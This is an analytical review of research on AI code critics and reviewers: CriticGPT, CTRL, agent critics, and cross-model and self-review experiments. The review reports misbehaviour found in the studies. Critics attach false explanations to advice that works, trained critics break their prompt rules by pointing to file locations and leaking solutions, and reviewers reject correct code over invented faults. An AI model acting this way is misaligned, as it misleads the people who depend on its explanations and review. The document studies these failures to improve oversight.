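CriticGPT was meant to improve people's ratings, so the researchers also tested it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. CriticGPT critiqued each one without using the search procedure. When a critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view.

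In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to substantially lower the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general, so the difference doesn't show that critiques made contractors four times as good at finding problems. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers, contractors using its critiques would have found problems in 6% of the whole set, the same share that second contractors found unaided, but they would have had to reread only that quarter. The result is good evidence that CriticGPT can direct attention to answers worth checking, including answers outside programming.

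Some of the 24% may also be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes gave wrong ratings after reading about invented problems. To measure how often this happened, the researchers needed tasks with a known right answer.

In an experiment with competition programming problems, contractors saw one program that passed its tests and one that failed them, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running any code. Critiques did not significantly improve their choices.

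The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation. The problems were so hard that ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve them, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique. It was also an early version without the search procedure, so the final CriticGPT might have done better. Still, this was the study's most direct test of whether critiques help people tell correct code from incorrect code, and it found no clear benefit.

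McAleese and colleagues also did not train a coder on the ratings people gave with CriticGPT's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better ratings, and that better ratings would lead to a better model. They note that this could fail if the critic removes some human biases but adds consistent ones of its own, which the coder would learn.

### From finding bugs to fixing them

McAleese and colleagues measured whether critiques mentioned bugs and whether people preferred them. No coder used a critique to revise its program, so any conclusion about repair is an inference.

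Such critiques would plausibly help, because inaccurate diagnoses seem to have limited self-repair in the experiment by Olausson and colleagues. A critic that finds the real fault more often should therefore lead to more successful repairs, if the coder can carry them out.

But a critique can identify a fault and still give poor advice on fixing it. For the `/safedir` program, CriticGPT recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which compares whole directory names instead of individual characters. This would keep out files in `/safedir2`, but it would not stop a symbolic link inside `/safedir` from leading to a file elsewhere, because the function does not check where links lead. CriticGPT had named both dangers and mentioned the alternative of "a more robust method", but a coder that simply used the recommended function would fix only one of them.

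Invented problems could also do more damage in repair than in rating, because a coder may change working code in response to a false comment that a contractor could delete. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the untrained critic did worse than a message with no diagnosis. CriticGPT might well have done better, but nobody has tested it in the same way.

The programs were also short, with answers in the training data averaging fewer than 400 tokens, and each task involved a single piece of code instead of a project with many files. Bugs in real software can span many lines and be hard to locate or explain, but McAleese and colleagues did not study such cases. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was starting to build similar critics into its rating process, but Trębacz and colleagues later wrote that CriticGPT itself "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

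Training a critic on human ratings also doesn't directly reward advice that a coder can use. The reward model predicts how a contractor will rate a critique, and two critiques with the same rating may lead to very different repairs. Xie and colleagues instead rewarded their critic when the revised program passed its tests.

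## Can a critic be trained on whether its advice leads to a fix?

Xie and colleagues trained a critic by passing its advice to a coder and testing the program the coder wrote in response. Their method, Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning (CTRL), needs only programming tasks with tests and no human judgements, unlike CriticGPT's training.

The critic and the coder both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open 32-billion-parameter model from 2024, and only the critic changed during training. Any improvement in the repairs therefore had to come from the critic's advice. Keeping the coder fixed also means the critic can work with commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain.

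### How CTRL works

Each critique contains an analysis of the program, suggestions for improving it, and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The critic is prompted not to give the solution directly. After training, the critic receives only the task and the program, not the test results, and the coder stops revising when the verdict is "correct".

The training used 18,820 competition problems and had five steps:

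1. The coder writes a program, and the researchers run the tests.
2. They turn the results into a hint. If the program passed, the hint recommends brief praise. If it failed every test, the hint recommends telling the coder to start again. If it passed only some tests, the hint gives a failed test with the expected and actual outputs, and if it crashed, the error message and the code responsible.
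3. The untrained critic uses the hint to write a critique, under instructions not to mention the hint. The researchers discard critiques that do.
4. They remove the hints and fine-tune the critic to write the same critiques from the task and program alone.
5. In the reinforcement learning stage, the critic writes new critiques and the coder revises its program in response. A critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests, and 0 otherwise.

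The hints were needed because Qwen2.5-Coder was a poor critic without them. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, its pass rate was 7.88% without review and 8.36% after it critiqued its own programs. Showing it the raw test results raised the rate to 8.97%. The rate was 11.76% when it wrote a critique based on those results before revising the program. The model could often explain a failure when it saw the test results, and the fine-tuning was meant to teach it to do so without them.

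Fine-tuning alone did not teach the critic to give advice that reliably led to fixes. The critic became better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, but the pass rate after review was still 8.36% because its advice led the coder to break many correct programs.

The reinforcement learning stage maximises

J = E[R(y)]

where y is the revised program, R(y) is its reward, and E is the average over tasks, first drafts, critiques and revisions. The first drafts include correct programs, so a critique that leads the coder to break one earns nothing.

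A single reward says little about a critique, because some programs are easy to repair with almost any advice and others are nearly impossible. CTRL therefore compares critiques of the same program. The critic writes eight, the coder makes one revision for each, and the advantage of critique i is

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Suppose two of the eight revisions pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two successful critiques have an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six have −0.58. Training makes the critic more likely to write critiques with a positive advantage and less likely to write the others. If all eight revisions pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the critic learns only from programs where the choice of critique seemed to matter. This algorithm is called group relative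 policy optimisation, or GRPO.

Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for CriticGPT. PPO normally relies on a value network, a second model that learns to predict the reward a partly written critique will eventually receive. Here its predictions were unstable. Their explanation is that a critique succeeds or fails as a whole, since an accurate analysis is of little use if the suggestion that follows is wrong, so the value network could not learn which parts had earned the reward. The rewards were also noisy because they depended partly on how the coder happened to respond. GRPO avoids the problem by using the average of the eight actual results instead of a prediction.

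### Results with two coders

The researchers tested the critic with its original coder and with GPT-4o, a stronger model it had not been paired with in training. The table shows pass rates after one round of review, except in the last column.

| Coder and tasks | No review | Untrained critic | GPT-4o as critic | CTRL | CTRL, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeContests | 7.88% | 8.36% | 10.67% | 11.76% | 16.24% |
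| Qwen2.5-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 30.54% | 32.14% | 32.32% | 33.21% | 33.39% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 77.83% | 77.83% | 77.46% | 78.84% | 78.68% |
| GPT-4o, CodeContests | 20.61% | 20.24% | 20.97% | 23.03% | 25.45% |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 32.32% | 35.36% | 34.82% | 33.39% | 34.11% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 77.67% | 76.67% | 77.41% | 77.83% | 77.94% |

Five rounds of CTRL's advice doubled Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate on CodeContests. Five rounds with the untrained critic raised it only to 9.21%, so the extra attempts alone do not explain the gain. One round of CTRL's advice matched the 11.76% that the untrained model reached with access to the test results.

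The usual resampling baseline does not apply here, because without test results a coder that wrote several fresh programs would have no way to pick which one to submit. A fairer baseline would have the critic choose among fresh programs, but the main results do not include it.

CTRL also helped GPT-4o on CodeContests, which Xie and colleagues present as evidence for scalable oversight. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic than with CTRL, and still did after five rounds (35.54% versus 34.11%).

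The exception may be chance, because the one-round gap between the two critics is only about two problems on a test set that, judging by the percentages, has 112. CTRL's lead over GPT-4o as a critic for Qwen2.5-Coder on CodeContests could also be chance, since it is about two problems out of 165. The five-round gain of 8.36 points on CodeContests, or about 14 problems, is better evidence. The results are averages over five runs, which reduces the noise from random sampling but not the uncertainty from testing on so few problems.

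The paper also reports how many programs changed from wrong to correct and from correct to wrong. It describes these figures as shares of the initially wrong and initially correct programs, but the arithmetic shows that they are shares of all tasks. For example, CTRL's figures on CodeContests are 4.73% and 0.85%, and 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 is exactly the final pass rate of 11.76. Dividing by the right totals gives the fix and regression rates for Qwen2.5-Coder:

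| Critic | Fix rate | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.5% | 23% |
| After fine-tuning only | 3.8% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 26% |
| CTRL | 5.1% | 11% |

CTRL's advice fixed about the same share of wrong programs as GPT-4o's. CTRL did better overall because its advice led the coder to break fewer correct programs. The breakage rates are rough, since the coder solved only about 13 of the 165 problems before review. Even after training, one round of CTRL's advice repaired only about one wrong program in twenty.

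### Does the critic have to be as large as the coder?

Xie and colleagues decided to train a 32-billion-parameter critic after a small experiment that used Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes as untrained critics. These critics could see the test results. The table shows the relative change in the CodeContests pass rate after review.

| Coder | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
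| 7B | −33% | +22% | −11% |
| 14B | −9% | −9% | +9% |
| 32B | 0% | +30% | +50% |

The researchers conclude that a critic weaker than its coder typically lowers the pass rate. The table only weakly supports this. In the three pairings where the critic was smaller than the coder, the pass rate changed by −9%, 0% and +30%. The worst result came from a 7B critic paired with a 7B coder.

The percentages are also very noisy. They are consistent with the coders having solved 9, 11 and 10 problems before review, so −33% would mean three fewer problems and +50% would mean five more. The 7B critic helped none of the coders and the 32B coder gained the most on average, but the experiment is too small to establish either pattern.

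### A passing revision can follow a wrong diagnosis

CTRL rewards a critique for what the coder does next, whether or not the critique is accurate. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counts the substrings that meet each condition and adds the two totals, so it double-counts any substring that meets both.

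CTRL's critique mentions the overlap, but it also wrongly claims that the program fails to consider every substring. It recommends replacing the whole method with nested loops that check each substring. A coder that followed this advice would probably get the right answer, although subtracting the overlap would have been a smaller change and produced a faster program.

Revisions based on advice from CTRL, the trained critic, resembled the original program less than revisions based on the untrained critic's advice did (average similarity 0.31 compared with 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1). On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs exceeded the time limit after CTRL's review, compared with 10.5% before review and 8.9% after a review by GPT-4o. The reward did not favor a small repair over a complete rewrite, as long as the new program finished within the time limit.

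*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes a stricter reward for tasks without tests. A critique is rewarded only if it identifies a real weakness, the model follows the advice, and the revision improves the aspect that the critique targeted. The paper requires all three because a better final answer does not prove that the critique caused the improvement. CTRL's comparison of eight critiques reduces this problem, because a program that the coder would have repaired anyway tends to pass regardless of the critique, but the comparison does not stop the critic from learning to attach false explanations to useful advice.

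In that case, a person reading the critique would be worse off than the coder. The coder needs only a suggestion that works, but someone who relies on the critique to understand the program also needs a true explanation.

### Rewarding revisions, ratings or verdicts

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, tested whether rewarding the revision works better than rewarding the critique itself. They trained the same five open models as critics in two ways. In one version, a judge model compared pairs of critiques, and the critic learned to write the kind that the judge preferred. In the other, the model that had written the original answer revised it five times for each critique, and the judge compared each revision with the original. The reward, which the researchers call critique utility, was

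CU = (1/M) × Σ PS(y_j, y_0)

where M is the number of revisions, y_0 is the original answer, and PS is 1 if the judge prefers revision y_j, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. Each pair went to the judge in both orders, because models often favour whichever answer comes first.

On MBPP, rewarding the revision gave better results for all five critics, by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points. With Llama 3 8B as the critic, accuracy was 35.8% before review, 39.3% with the untrained critic, 39.0% after training on preferred critiques and 41.1% after training on revisions. The two trained versions also used different training algorithms, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

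Human evaluators then compared the revision-trained Llama critic with three other critics on 200 answers, 40 of them code. The margins below are the Llama critic's share of wins minus its share of losses.

| Compared with | Margin for critiques | Margin for the resulting revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | +50.5 points | +19.5 points |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | +31.0 points | +22.5 points |
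| Llama 3 8B, trained on preferred critiques | +8.5 points | +20.5 points |

People liked the preference-trained critic's critiques almost as much as the revision-trained critic's, and much more than the 70B model's. But the preference-trained critic's critiques led to revisions no better than those that followed the 70B model's critiques. This is a reason to doubt that a critic trained on ratings, as CriticGPT was, will give a coder the most useful advice.

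Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, combined the two kinds of reward. They rewarded their 7-billion-parameter critic for well-written critiques, as scored mainly by GPT-5.2, and for improvement in the program's test score after revision. The critic, which began as a model for writing mathematical proofs, lists what a correct program must do and which of these requirements the draft misses.

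Training the critic made only a small difference. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems, the coder solved 36 alone, 64 with the untrained critic, 62 after the critic's fine-tuning and 69 after reinforcement learning. On 148 hard BigCodeBench problems, reinforcement learning raised the number solved from 62 to 63. The coder working alone had a single attempt, so some of the jump from 36 to 64 may come from the chance to try again. SCOPE's critic had only 528 examples for fine-tuning, and a larger set might have helped more.

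A critic can also be trained only on whether its verdicts are correct. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, rewarded a model for correctly judging whether a program was right, regardless of its explanation, hoping that this practice would make it a better coder. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 47.2 across several coding benchmarks when judging tasks made up 20% of its training and ordinary coding tasks the rest, compared with 45.7 after training on coding alone. Training only on judging tasks produced an average of 44.5, slightly below the 44.8 the model scored before this training.

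The resulting model wrote better code, but its reviews of its own finished programs were not useful. Ruan and colleagues had it write ten programs for each problem and judge each program 64 times. Submitting the program with the most favourable verdicts did not improve its score.

In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) trained the coder and the critic together. The critic learned to predict whether a program would pass and what type of failure it would have, such as a syntax error or a timeout. The coder learned from the test results and the critic's scores, which counted for more when they agreed with the tests on the same group of programs. With Qwen3-8B, the average pass rate on six benchmarks was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for a coder trained on test results alone.

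The coder changed too, so this result cannot show how much the critic's advice helped. The critic was rewarded for naming the right type of failure, whether or not the coder could fix it.

### Strategic advice for a coding agent

The critics described so far review a single short program. A coding agent may take more than a hundred steps to fix a bug in a large project, reading files, running commands and editing code. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to advise much larger agents during this work.

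Every five or ten steps, the critic reads a record of what the agent has done. It checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step, misunderstanding the problem or failing to test a change, and then gives one or two sentences of guidance. The critic's instructions forbid it to write code or commands, or to say where in the code to look. The researchers reasoned that a small critic would be worse at such details than the agent.

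In one case, an agent working on a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, used an editing command that inserted another copy of the same method each time it ran. The critic pointed out the duplicates and told the agent to edit the file differently. Ten steps later, the agent submitted a correct patch.

The training had two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6 commented on agents' attempts at 500 training tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate its comments. The small critics learned the error categories well but gave worse guidance than Opus. A judge model rated 67% of a sample of Opus's comments as both correct and specific, compared with 29% for a fine-tuned critic. More than half of that critic's comments pointed in the right direction but were too vague.

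The second stage was meant to correct this in the 4B critic. The critic wrote ten comments at the same point in a task, and a judge model picked the best and worst for correctness and clarity. The researchers then trained the critic with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text.

Neither stage rewarded the critic for a successful fix, whereas CTRL did. Gandhi and colleagues kept comments from failed attempts because they thought success depended more on the agent than on the critic. An agent also receives many comments during one task, so the final result is weak evidence of whether any single comment helped.

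They tested the critics on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified with six agents, none of which changed during training:

| Model behind the agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Fully trained 4B critic | Fine-tuned 8B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
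| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

With the better of the two trained critics, the agents gained 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Comparison with the untrained 4B critic better measures the effect of training, because the trained and untrained critics both interrupted the agent and reminded it to submit its work when it was running out of steps. In that comparison, the fully trained 4B critic added 4.2 to 18.0 points.

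Some of the improvement came from getting agents to finish. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in 36% of its attempts without a critic and in 79% with the trained 4B critic. Without a critic, GPT-OSS-20B ran the same command three times in a row in nearly every attempt. An agent that rarely gets stuck would have less to gain from this kind of help. None of the six agents solved more than 22% of the bugs without a critic, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small critic could help the strongest agents of 2026.

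Good advice did not always lead these agents to a fix either. On another Django bug, the critic commented 13 times and repeatedly recommended the same line of investigation, but the agent stopped acting on the advice.

With the 8B critic, the two Qwen agents cost $0.03 to $0.04 per task, including the critic, compared with $0.17 to $0.27 with Opus as the critic. But Opus's advice was much more effective, raising Qwen3-32B's success rate to 26.8% and Qwen3-Next-80B's to 38.2%.

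### How much of the patch did the critic write?

Opus helped even more when it could give detailed instructions, including code. The success rate then rose from 26.8% to 40.6% with Qwen3-32B and from 38.2% to 48.0% with Qwen3-Next-80B. Gandhi and colleagues investigated whether the agents had understood the advice better or copied the solution.

On a sample of 50 tasks, agents copied some of the lines in their submitted patches directly from Opus's comments. With detailed comments every five steps, copied lines made up more than 30% of the patch in 23 of 50 cases. With high-level comments, they did so in only 1 of 50. The average share of copied lines was 32% with detailed comments and 1% with high-level ones. When Opus commented every ten steps, the share exceeded 30% in 10 of 49 patches with detailed comments and in none with high-level ones.

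In one task, Opus wrote out a faulty method and its corrected version, and the agent copied the correction into a patch that passed the tests. In another, Opus suggested changing some existing classes or possibly adding a new one. The agent added a class, which the developers' own fix did not need, and its patch failed the tests. Lines from Opus's comments made up 70% of that patch.

This is good evidence of solution leakage, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Agents solved 32 of the 50 tasks with detailed comments and 22 with high-level ones, and the researchers attribute the difference to copying. The totals alone do not show whether the ten additional successes came from the heavily copied patches, and detailed comments may also have helped by explaining the fault better.

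Counting copied lines misses solutions that the critic describes in words. CTRL's advice to check every substring with nested loops contained no code, but it specified almost the whole program. Xie and colleagues did not measure this kind of leakage, and their reward would encourage it, because a critic gets the same reward for describing a working solution as for explaining the fault. The main safeguard was an instruction telling the critic not to give direct solutions.

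In two of the examples published in *Steer, Don't Solve*, a trained critic directed the agent to a particular line in a named file, although its prompt told it not to say where to look. The researchers measured copying only with Opus as the critic, so the amount of leakage from their own trained critics is unknown.

They also fine-tuned an 8B critic on Opus's detailed comments to see whether a small model could learn to give similar help. With this critic, Qwen3-32B solved 12.6% of tasks and Qwen3-Next-80B solved 24.6%, compared with 13.8% and 25.2% with the critic trained on high-level comments. The differences are six and three tasks out of 500, too few to show that high-level training is better. But the large advantage of detailed advice disappeared when a small model had to write it, which suggests that the advantage depended on Opus's ability to solve the task itself.

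### Advice from earlier attempts

Strategic advice can also leak information without containing any code. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent advice on 41 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. To prepare the advice, they searched earlier attempts at these tasks for decisions where one approach led to success and another to failure. An adviser model then chose between the two approaches without seeing their outcomes, and the agent received the adviser's choices before starting work.

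The adviser and the agent both came from Qwen3.6-27B. To train the adviser, the researchers told one copy of the model which approach had worked and had it write out its reasoning. Another copy then learned to reproduce that reasoning without being told the answer, much as CTRL's critic learned to write critiques without the hints. On tasks it had not trained on, the adviser chose the successful approach in 74% of decisions, compared with 53% for the original model.

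The agent solved 14.6% of the tasks without advice, 33.7% with the adviser's choices and 39.0% when the advice was correct at every decision. The adviser therefore provided most of the benefit of perfect advice.

However, the advice depended on knowledge that a critic facing a new bug would not have. The important decisions, and a successful approach for each, were already known from earlier attempts. Every note named one approach to take and one to avoid, so the agent learned of the approach that had worked even when the adviser chose wrongly. Pan and colleagues did not test randomly chosen advice, which would have shown how much the adviser's judgement added. The notes also included an instruction to run tests before submitting, which may have helped regardless of the adviser's choices.

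Even when the agent was given the approach that had worked before at every decision, it still had to write the code, and it failed 25 of the 41 tasks.

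## When does review help, and when does it break correct code?

CTRL's main advantage over GPT-4o as a critic was that its advice broke fewer correct programs, which matters more as coding models improve. In an experiment with two strong models in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, review raised one model's pass rate by up to 18 percentage points and lowered the other's by up to 9.

### Claude and GPT-5.5 review each other

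Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, each wrote Python programs for the same 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer saw only the problem statement and the draft, with no test results, and could not run the program. It was told to look for bugs, missed edge cases and inefficiencies, and then to return either the original draft or an improved version.

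| Coder | Reviewer | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Break-even pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 90% |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 91% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 71% |

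The last column applies the rule that review raises the pass rate only if the coder starts below the break-even point, f/(f + r). GPT-5.5 started well below it with either reviewer, so both helped. Claude started 20 points above the break-even point for GPT-5.5's reviews, and those reviews lowered its pass rate. All three changes were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the loss only narrowly (adjusted p = 0.046). The fix rates for Claude's drafts are very uncertain because only ten of those drafts were wrong.

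GPT-5.5 broke a larger share of Claude's correct drafts than of its own, but the difference could be due to chance. Even if it had reviewed Claude's drafts as well as its own, fixing 64% of the incorrect ones and breaking 7% of the correct ones, Claude's pass rate would have fallen to about 90.3%, because 106 of Claude's drafts were already correct and only 10 needed fixing.

When GPT-5.5 wrote the code and Claude reviewed it, the pair solved 13 tasks that it missed with the roles reversed, and missed 5 that it solved with the roles reversed. This difference was not significant (adjusted p = 0.144), so the experiment does not establish that either order produces better programs.

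### Repairing the draft or replacing it

The reviewer also wrote the final program, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the diagnosis. Olausson and colleagues, by contrast, had the weaker model write every repair and changed only who explained the fault.

Claude could have ignored GPT-5.5's drafts and solved the problems from scratch. Working alone, it failed 10 of the 116 tasks, so it must have solved at least 23 of the 33 that GPT-5.5 failed. As a reviewer, it solved 26 of those 33, so reading the drafts may have added little or nothing. Claude alone also passed two more tasks than Claude reviewing GPT-5.5, at about half the cost ($0.23 per task compared with $0.44).

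GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts is better evidence that reading a draft helps. Self-review raised its pass rate from 71.6% to 84.5%. Discarding every draft and writing a new program would have left the expected rate at 71.6%, because without tests GPT-5.5 could not choose the better program. Self-review still cost more than using Claude alone ($0.31 per task), but it was faster, taking 68 seconds instead of 86.

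Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the programs' logic. In one published example, Claude fixed a GPT-5.5 program only by removing formatting marks that had stopped the scoring software from reading it. If several of GPT-5.5's 33 failures were like this, the experiment overstates how much review improved its code.

In *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote patches for 12 real issues from open-source projects and reviewed each other's work. The model that wrote each patch then decided which comments to act on. Review did not change whether the patch passed the hidden tests in any of the 40 completed runs. Thirty-six patches failed both before and after review, and the other 4 passed both times.

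The conditions were unusually hard. For nine of the issues, the models received only the title, and every completed run on those nine failed. A reviewer who doesn't know what a program should do can hardly say what is wrong with it. The experiment also had only four correct patches, far too few to estimate how often review breaks working code.

### Which edits did the damage?

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* concludes that helpful reviews repair a small flaw in a sound draft, while harmful ones replace a working draft with a worse program. In one harmful case, Claude had used a sorted list to find the median of a moving window. GPT-5.5 replaced the list with a heap, and the new program failed.

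Other examples from the same study do not fit this pattern. GPT-5.5 replaced the whole algorithm in one of its three successful repairs of Claude's drafts, and it broke one of its own correct programs by deleting a single check for an edge case. The researchers did not measure how often each reviewer rewrote a program, and they present the pattern as an interpretation.

They also suggest that Claude checks its work more thoroughly while writing, which would leave a reviewer less to find. Claude took 86 seconds per draft and GPT-5.5 took 39, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

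The instructions probably contributed, because they told the reviewer to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs, which gives it a reason to rewrite working code. The reviewer could return the draft unchanged, but it never had to decide separately whether the draft needed changing. The researchers propose asking the reviewer to make that decision first.

### Reviewers find faults that are not there

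Models reject a lot of correct code even when they only have to give a verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 small programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether each program met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

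The table shows over-rejection, the share of correct programs that each model rejected, on the HumanEval tasks.

| Reviewer | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

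All five models rejected more correct programs when they had to supply a fix than when they gave only a verdict. The third prompt asked for the verdict first, so the rejections could not have resulted from an explanation the models had already written. The request for a fix alone seems to have made them more likely to find a fault.

Stricter reviewers missed fewer bugs, but this gain was small compared with the number of additional correct programs they rejected. GPT-4o accepted four faulty HumanEval programs with the first prompt and none with the third, but it rejected 77 more correct programs with the third.

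These rates are not precise. When Jin and Chen reran the third prompt for a later experiment, Claude's over-rejection rate on HumanEval was 46.0% instead of 36.0%, so the increase from 34.1% to 36.0% in the table means little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also the only model tested from a recent family.

When the models explained why they had rejected a correct program, 48.2% of the explanations claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it. Another 14.1% cited a requirement that was not in the task, 13.2% claimed a boundary error (such as "less than" instead of "less than or equal to"), and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

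Some of these rejections may have been reasonable. The task descriptions are short, and Jin and Chen acknowledge that a model might reject the reference program because it read an ambiguous requirement in another plausible way. This could be one reason Claude rejected 58.5% of the correct programs in MBPP, even with the simplest prompt.

The models explained the symptoms of real bugs more reliably than the causes. When they correctly rejected a faulty program, GPT-4o judged that their explanations matched the known symptom at least 91% of the time but the known type of bug only 38 to 75% of the time.

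The second figure may understate how useful the explanations were. In one example, a function that counts digits stopped when the remaining number was 12 instead of 0. The reviewer named the faulty condition and gave the right one, but the judge marked the diagnosis as a mismatch because the reviewer had described the bug as missing logic instead of a wrong value. A coder could have fixed the program from that explanation.

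### From a false rejection to a broken answer

A reviewer that wrongly rejects a program doesn't always break it, because the revised version may still be correct or the coder may refuse to change anything. The regression rate is therefore the product of two quantities:

r = (share of correct answers rejected) × (share of those that become wrong)

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) measured both on olympiad mathematics problems instead of code. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 52 of 100 problems correctly. Three models then accepted or rejected each answer and explained their rejections. They were Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b (an open OpenAI model) and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Gemini wrote all the revisions, so this design separates the critique from the revision, unlike the Claude and GPT-5.5 experiment.

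| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Gemini caught the most wrong answers, but it also rejected 35% of its own correct ones. It ignored 15 of these 18 false rejections and gave the same answer again, but the three answers it changed all became wrong. If it had changed the other 15 with the same result, its accuracy would have fallen to 43%, below the 52% it reached without review. In the Claude and GPT-5.5 experiment, the reviewer wrote the final program, so no coder could ignore a false complaint.

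The regression rate can therefore be low even when the reviewer gives bad feedback, if the coder rarely follows it. The same reviewer could break much more correct code with a coder that followed feedback more readily.

Tanveer distinguishes choosing which answers to reject from improving the rejected ones. The reviewers clearly differed in how well they chose, since Gemini rejected 17 correct answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b never rejected a correct answer that Gemini accepted. The evidence that they differed in how well they improved answers is weaker. When Gemini changed its answer, the new one was a successful repair 26% of the time after its own critique and 50% of the time after gpt-oss-20b's. This difference was not significant (p = 0.096), but with so few revisions the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

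Many revisions replaced one wrong answer with another. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reports the same pattern on reasoning tasks in which models debated or self-corrected. When a model flagged a wrong answer, the replacement it gave was also wrong 53 to 94% of the time, depending on the model and task.

The title of Tanveer's paper attributes the difference in rejections to capability, but the experiment used only one model at each level, so the difference could also come from self-review or from some other property of the two models. The gap in final accuracy between self-review and gpt-oss-20b was not significant (p = 0.238).

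A rate limit also cut off 16 of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances. This makes the reviewer look worse at catching errors, as Tanveer notes, but may also make it look better at accepting correct answers. If all 16 had been false rejections, its false-rejection rate would have been 33%, close to Gemini's. That is very unlikely, but the true rate may well be higher than 2%.

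### Is a different model a safer reviewer?

Results on code do not support the claim that a different model generally makes fewer false complaints than the model that wrote the code. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 texts written by Claude Opus 4.6, including ten Python modules. The reviewers were three models from other companies and new sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 that did not see the earlier conversation.

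On the Python modules, Claude found 36.7% of the planted errors, and 46.9% of its complaints matched a planted error. GPT-5.4 found 40.0% of the errors, but only 35.6% of its complaints matched one. On technical tutorials the ranking reversed, and every outside reviewer did better overall than Claude.

The comparison on code is rough because it covers only ten modules and GPT-5.4 saw the original request while Claude did not. The scoring also counted any complaint that matched no planted error as a false alarm, even if it described a real fault. Song warns that no raw output survives for the Claude reviews, so nobody can check those records.

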